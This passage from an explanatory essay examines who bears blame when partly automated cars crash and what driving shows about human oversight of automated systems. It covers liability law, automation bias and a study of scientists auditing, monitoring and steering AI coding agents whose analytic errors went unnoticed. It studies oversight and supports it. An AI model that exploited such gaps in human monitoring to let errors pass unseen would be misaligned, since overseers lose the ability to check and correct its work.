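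The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company should not face punitive damages when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be one-third responsible for a death and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Whether Tesla did is for the appeals court to review.

One verdict does not establish a pattern, and a settlement usually produces no public ruling on how fault is divided. Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Plaintiffs also depend on data that the manufacturer holds. Electrek reported that the judge in the Key Largo case penalised Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs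 did not exist.

### When is it fair to blame the driver?

A driver who agrees to supervise a car and then looks away has done something wrong, even though the job is difficult. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, and monitoring a car does not force anyone to stream a television show. McGee would have been careless to search the floor at 100 km/h in any car. In some crashes the automation hardly matters. A Tesla in Texas hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

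This defence of blaming the driver works best when she made a choice she could easily have avoided. It works less well when her attention faded after a long, uneventful drive, and it fails for people like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to brake. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine an ordinary, conscientious person in the same seat. If that person would very probably have prevented the crash, the driver is at fault. If many such people would have failed to prevent it, the task was unreasonable, and whoever set it bears much of the responsibility.

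By this test, a supervising job is unreasonable when it combines long periods of inactivity with only a few seconds to respond, or when the driver cannot know what the car has detected. Signing the terms of use does not make the job reasonable, because a buyer cannot meaningfully accept a risk she cannot judge. An employee may understand the system better but have less say over her working conditions. Vasquez, for example, could have put her phone away but had no power to bring back the second person who used to ride in the car.

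The driver's fault does not excuse the manufacturer, either. The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If it is typical, a company can foresee it and has a duty to guard against it, while the driver still has a duty to resist it. The Florida jury could assign each party a percentage of the fault. A criminal court considers each defendant separately, so convicting Vasquez did not require clearing Uber.

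The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo were both at fault, so these cases don't show companies shifting blame onto innocent people. They support the narrower claim that it is unfair to consider only the driver's responsibility, as happened in the criminal proceedings in Arizona.

### Meaningful human control

One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, which means designing systems so that responsibility falls on someone who can bear it. The idea comes from debates over autonomous weapons and requires more than a person with access to a brake pedal. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the need to slow down for someone crossing the road. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who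 understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition because its software did not treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as a reason to slow down. The tracing condition is more complicated to apply because, although Vasquez knew her duties, the engineers who introduced the one-second delay understood its consequences better than she could. Responsibility can therefore be traced to someone other than the person in the driver's seat, which helps keep that person from becoming a moral crumple zone.

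In 2025 Suryana and colleagues at Delft applied both conditions to interviews with Tesla users and found shortcomings in each. The cars were not always as safe as drivers expected, particularly in bad weather or on poor roads. Drivers also differed in their confidence and in how closely they followed the safety instructions, which made it harder to assign responsibility. Interviews can show what drivers believe about their control, but not how well they would cope in an emergency. Other Delft researchers have worked on adapting the time drivers get to take over, which could bring the demands on them closer to what they can do.

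Meaningful human control is a standard for design and does not determine who pays after a crash. A manufacturer could also misuse it by training drivers thoroughly and then blaming them for every failure. To prevent this, a regulator would have to test whether people can do what they are trained to do.

### Moving liability to the company

The law can also change who is responsible for how a car drives. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must then take on that responsibility.

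The person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. She is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but keeps other duties, including insurance and being fit to drive. If the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, she must resume control within a set period. That period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must deal safely with the situation if she does not respond. Once the period ends, she can again be liable as a driver, so a decision about how many seconds people need also affects when they can be prosecuted.

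Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay first when an insured self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, so victims do not have to prove a software defect before receiving compensation. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions need further regulations before they take effect. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of self-driving passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the full system of authorisation and immunity is not yet operating at the end of 2026.

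Even if the Act had been fully in force, Vasquez and McGee would both have been legally responsible as drivers, because their cars required constant monitoring. The Act gives immunity only to people whom the manufacturer has released from having to watch the road.

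## What does driving show about human oversight of other automated systems?

Driving shows that a person in charge of a machine can miss its mistakes even when she is watching. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the job. A benefits official or a scientist may have hours to check a machine's work and can often correct a mistake afterwards, while a driver usually has neither advantage.

O'Neill's own examples come from welfare services and body sensors, and he studies both through error. In an endorsement of O'Neill's *Cultural Techniques of Biosensing* (2026), the media scholar Sun-ha Hong says its lesson is that attempts to turn bodies into data keep producing errors nobody can eliminate, and that this failure defines people's relationship to technology. Before the book came out, O'Neill had arranged to spend four months researching automation, work and error with his Fulbright host,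 Mike Ananny, according to Deakin University's *Fulbright scholar strengthens research ties to the United States* (2025).

### Errors as evidence of assumptions

Ananny treats an error as evidence of how people assumed a system would work. In *Oops?*, the introduction to a collection of short essays on failing systems, Ananny and Hudson (2025) argue that "working" and "failing" depend on whose standards count. The response to an error also shows who has the power to diagnose it, repair it and assign responsibility. In January 2025, for example, a glitch sent false fire evacuation alerts to phones in Los Angeles. Alert systems rely on people's trust as well as on software, and officials feared that residents would ignore accurate warnings later.

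The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had a one-second delay before braking, which made sense only if the safety driver was already watching the road. Federal investigators could uncover assumptions like this because they had the car's data. A person whose benefits stop after an automated decision may have no comparable evidence.

Some apparent errors are also deliberate. In the same collection, Eugene Jang describes healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software for financial gain. Adding a reviewer will achieve little if the company profits from the mistakes and controls the reviewer's job. Ananny and Hudson offer a way to investigate such failures but don't estimate how often human oversight prevents them.

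### Supervising statistical decisions

Maya Indira Ganesh, who studies the culture and philosophy of technology, argues that when a machine has learned its behaviour from data, operators cannot intervene in its calculations, yet companies and the law still expect them to deal with the results. Software in an automated car, for example, classifies objects by statistical patterns. In the fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the software did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver could have braked, but he had no way to correct the classification.

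Ganesh calls such contradictions "ironies of autonomy", adapting Bainbridge's phrase. Another irony is that cars sold as a release from driving depend on a lot of human work. People label images online to teach the software to recognise objects, and drivers step in when it fails. Ganesh interviewed 20 experts in Germany, India and the United States but only two Tesla owners, so her research offers more evidence about how the industry thinks of supervisors than about how drivers behave.

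Her argument also needs a qualification, because a driver can see a trailer through the windscreen and brake for it without understanding the statistics. An official who receives only a risk score has no independent view of the case. She could get one by reading the file or phoning the applicant, but that takes up the time her agency hoped to save by buying the software.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often respond to a machine's weaknesses by requiring a person to take part in its decisions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call this the "MABA-MABA trap". The name is short for "men are better at, machines are better at" and comes from the lists engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work between people and machines. Lawmakers fall into the trap when they assume that a person will supply whatever the machine lacks, without asking whether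 she can do so while working with that machine.

Partly automated cars illustrate the mistake. Someone who would brake for a rubbish bag while driving may wait for the car to brake while supervising it, as some of the Volvo drivers did. Having a person watch seems sensible because people are good at recognising unusual obstacles, which software sometimes misses, but neither list would reveal this weakness in the combination.

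Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 US government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Price expects medical AI to do great good, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. Despite this disagreement, the co-authors agree that lawmakers should decide what the person is there to do, and they distinguish nine roles that person could have.

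| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt a result to an unusual situation |
| Resilience | Step in or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people it affects |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or serve as proof that someone has acted |
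| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

A supervising driver has corrective and resilience roles. After a crash, she is often given the accountability role too, even if she couldn't have prevented the crash, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Friction, or slowing the system down, is of little use to her because a car travelling at 100 km/h can't pause while she thinks.

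The evidence from driving counts against only some reasons for keeping a person in the loop. An applicant for benefits may want someone to hear her case and explain the decision, even if that person rarely catches an error. Missing most errors doesn't justify abolishing that person's job, but the job should not be presented as a safety measure.

### What the rules require

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. Article 14 of the final Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems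 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties require much more than putting a person next to a machine, but neither article sets a standard for how many errors the overseers must catch. The crashes of the trained Volvo drivers suggest that being aware of a system's limits may not be enough.

The duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into products under EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cars largely fall under separate vehicle-approval law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls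 the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and objects that lawmakers postponed them instead of reducing them.

Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to the lessons from driving. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed. One is that a system will operate only under the conditions its designers planned for. Another is that it will hand control to a person in unusual cases, which a Level 2 car fails to do when its sensors miss an obstacle. A third is that automation leaves human judgement unaffected.

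American policy for government AI also relies heavily on human review. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* that human review is fast becoming the default safeguard, both in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in state legislation.

### AI agents in a biology laboratory

An AI agent receives a goal, plans how to reach it and acts through other software, so its supervisor has to judge its methods as well as its results. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team wanted to know whether an agent could complete a well-defined task in a way scientists would accept as sound. Passi and Singh describe three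 ways of overseeing such work.

Post-hoc auditing means checking an agent's work after it finishes. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

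Such checks can take longer than the task justifies. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them.

Real-time monitoring means checking work while it is under way. For a task on how flies walk, the lead researcher used a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something was wrong with the data. But the graph could still look plausible if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the example is better evidence for well-chosen quick checks than for live supervision.

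Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The scientists disagreed about how much to specify. Detailed instructions could give away the solution they wanted to test for, while brief ones left the agent to guess the method. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

Passi and Singh conclude that intervention depends on knowing the system, seeing enough of what it does and having real control over its actions. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it, and the Volvo drivers likewise could not tell when to brake.

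Passi and Singh make separate recommendations for the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it, provide usable controls with guidance on what they do, and select information to suit the task and the user. Organisations should secure access to incident records and independent review before they adopt an agent. They should also give overseers time, training and the authority to halt the agent's work, and set up team and organisational checks so that oversight does not depend on one user. The fieldwork supports these proposals by showing how errors stay hidden, but Passi and Singh did not test whether the proposals reduce those errors.

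### Time to act and the chance to undo

Most supervisors outside transport have longer to act than a driver does. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, correctly judged in 1983 that warnings of an American nuclear attack were false. It says that he had 30 minutes, whereas today's automated systems decide in milliseconds.

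An automated system can decide quickly and still leave a person time to review the decision. Designers can make an agent wait for approval before it deletes a file, but they can't make a moving car wait. In an office, a shortage of time is more likely to come from the workload. An official who must review 100 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, even if no single case is urgent.

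Many errors outside driving are also reversible. A laboratory can repeat an analysis, and a company can restore a deleted file if it has a backup. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, although that will not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. But people can reverse only the errors they notice. A crash is obvious, while labels that are off by one frame could go unnoticed and end up in a published paper. Supervisors in such settings have more opportunity than drivers to correct mistakes, but they are less likely to find out when they have missed one.

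### What training can achieve

Pilots and air-defence crews are a useful comparison because they receive the training that most drivers lack. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that Tesla drivers can receive new features in a software update, with written notes but no exam. Pilots are highly trained and closely monitored, and they usually stick to one type of aircraft. Flying has become safer overall with automation, though the brief does not separate the effect of training from that of better aircraft and procedures.

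Training does not help much with a system that operators don't know about or understand. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it adequately to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could override the software, and Boeing had relied on them to contain a failure without establishing how they would react. American investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger. On Air France Flight 447, the crew knew the autopilot had disconnected, but there were so many warnings that it was hard to work out what was happening.

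Training can also teach people to trust a machine too much. The US Army's Patriot system can identify and shoot down missiles and aircraft. The Army preferred to run it in automatic mode for speed, and reviewers criticised the Army's training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator approved firing at a wrongly identified target. The approval step did not prevent these errors because the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

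Even well-trained supervisors may lose their skills if they stop practising. Bangor University cites a 2025 study of clinicians who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they began using AI regularly. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it is more direct evidence of lost skill than researchers have for drivers.

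### The power to refuse

A driver has more power to overrule her machine than many office workers do, because she can brake without asking anyone. Aircraft makers have disagreed about how much of this power pilots should have. Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from flying the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing gives warnings that pilots can override. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it clearly.

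The US Navy gives its crews more say over AEGIS, a missile-defence system much like Patriot. Several sailors help to identify each radar contact, even when the system can do so automatically. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. This mistake was the crew's, whereas the Patriot operators had accepted one made by their system. The brief compares individual disasters and gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show which service's approach is safer.

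In offices, people are usually under pressure to agree with the automated system. Spatola writes in Tech Policy Press that people in highly automated work become worse at detecting errors over time, especially when the trouble of questioning the system outweighs the benefit they expect from checking it. An official may have the legal right to reject a recommendation but face a backlog, a target and a manager who wants an explanation for every rejection.

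However, giving people more power to refuse does not always improve decisions. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight as a general remedy because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so reject an AI system's advice when they would benefit most from following it. He proposes that people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the system.

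Deferring to the machine could make sense with a decision aid that has proved more accurate than its users on the cases they face. It would be dangerous in a partly automated car, because the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle were already doing so.
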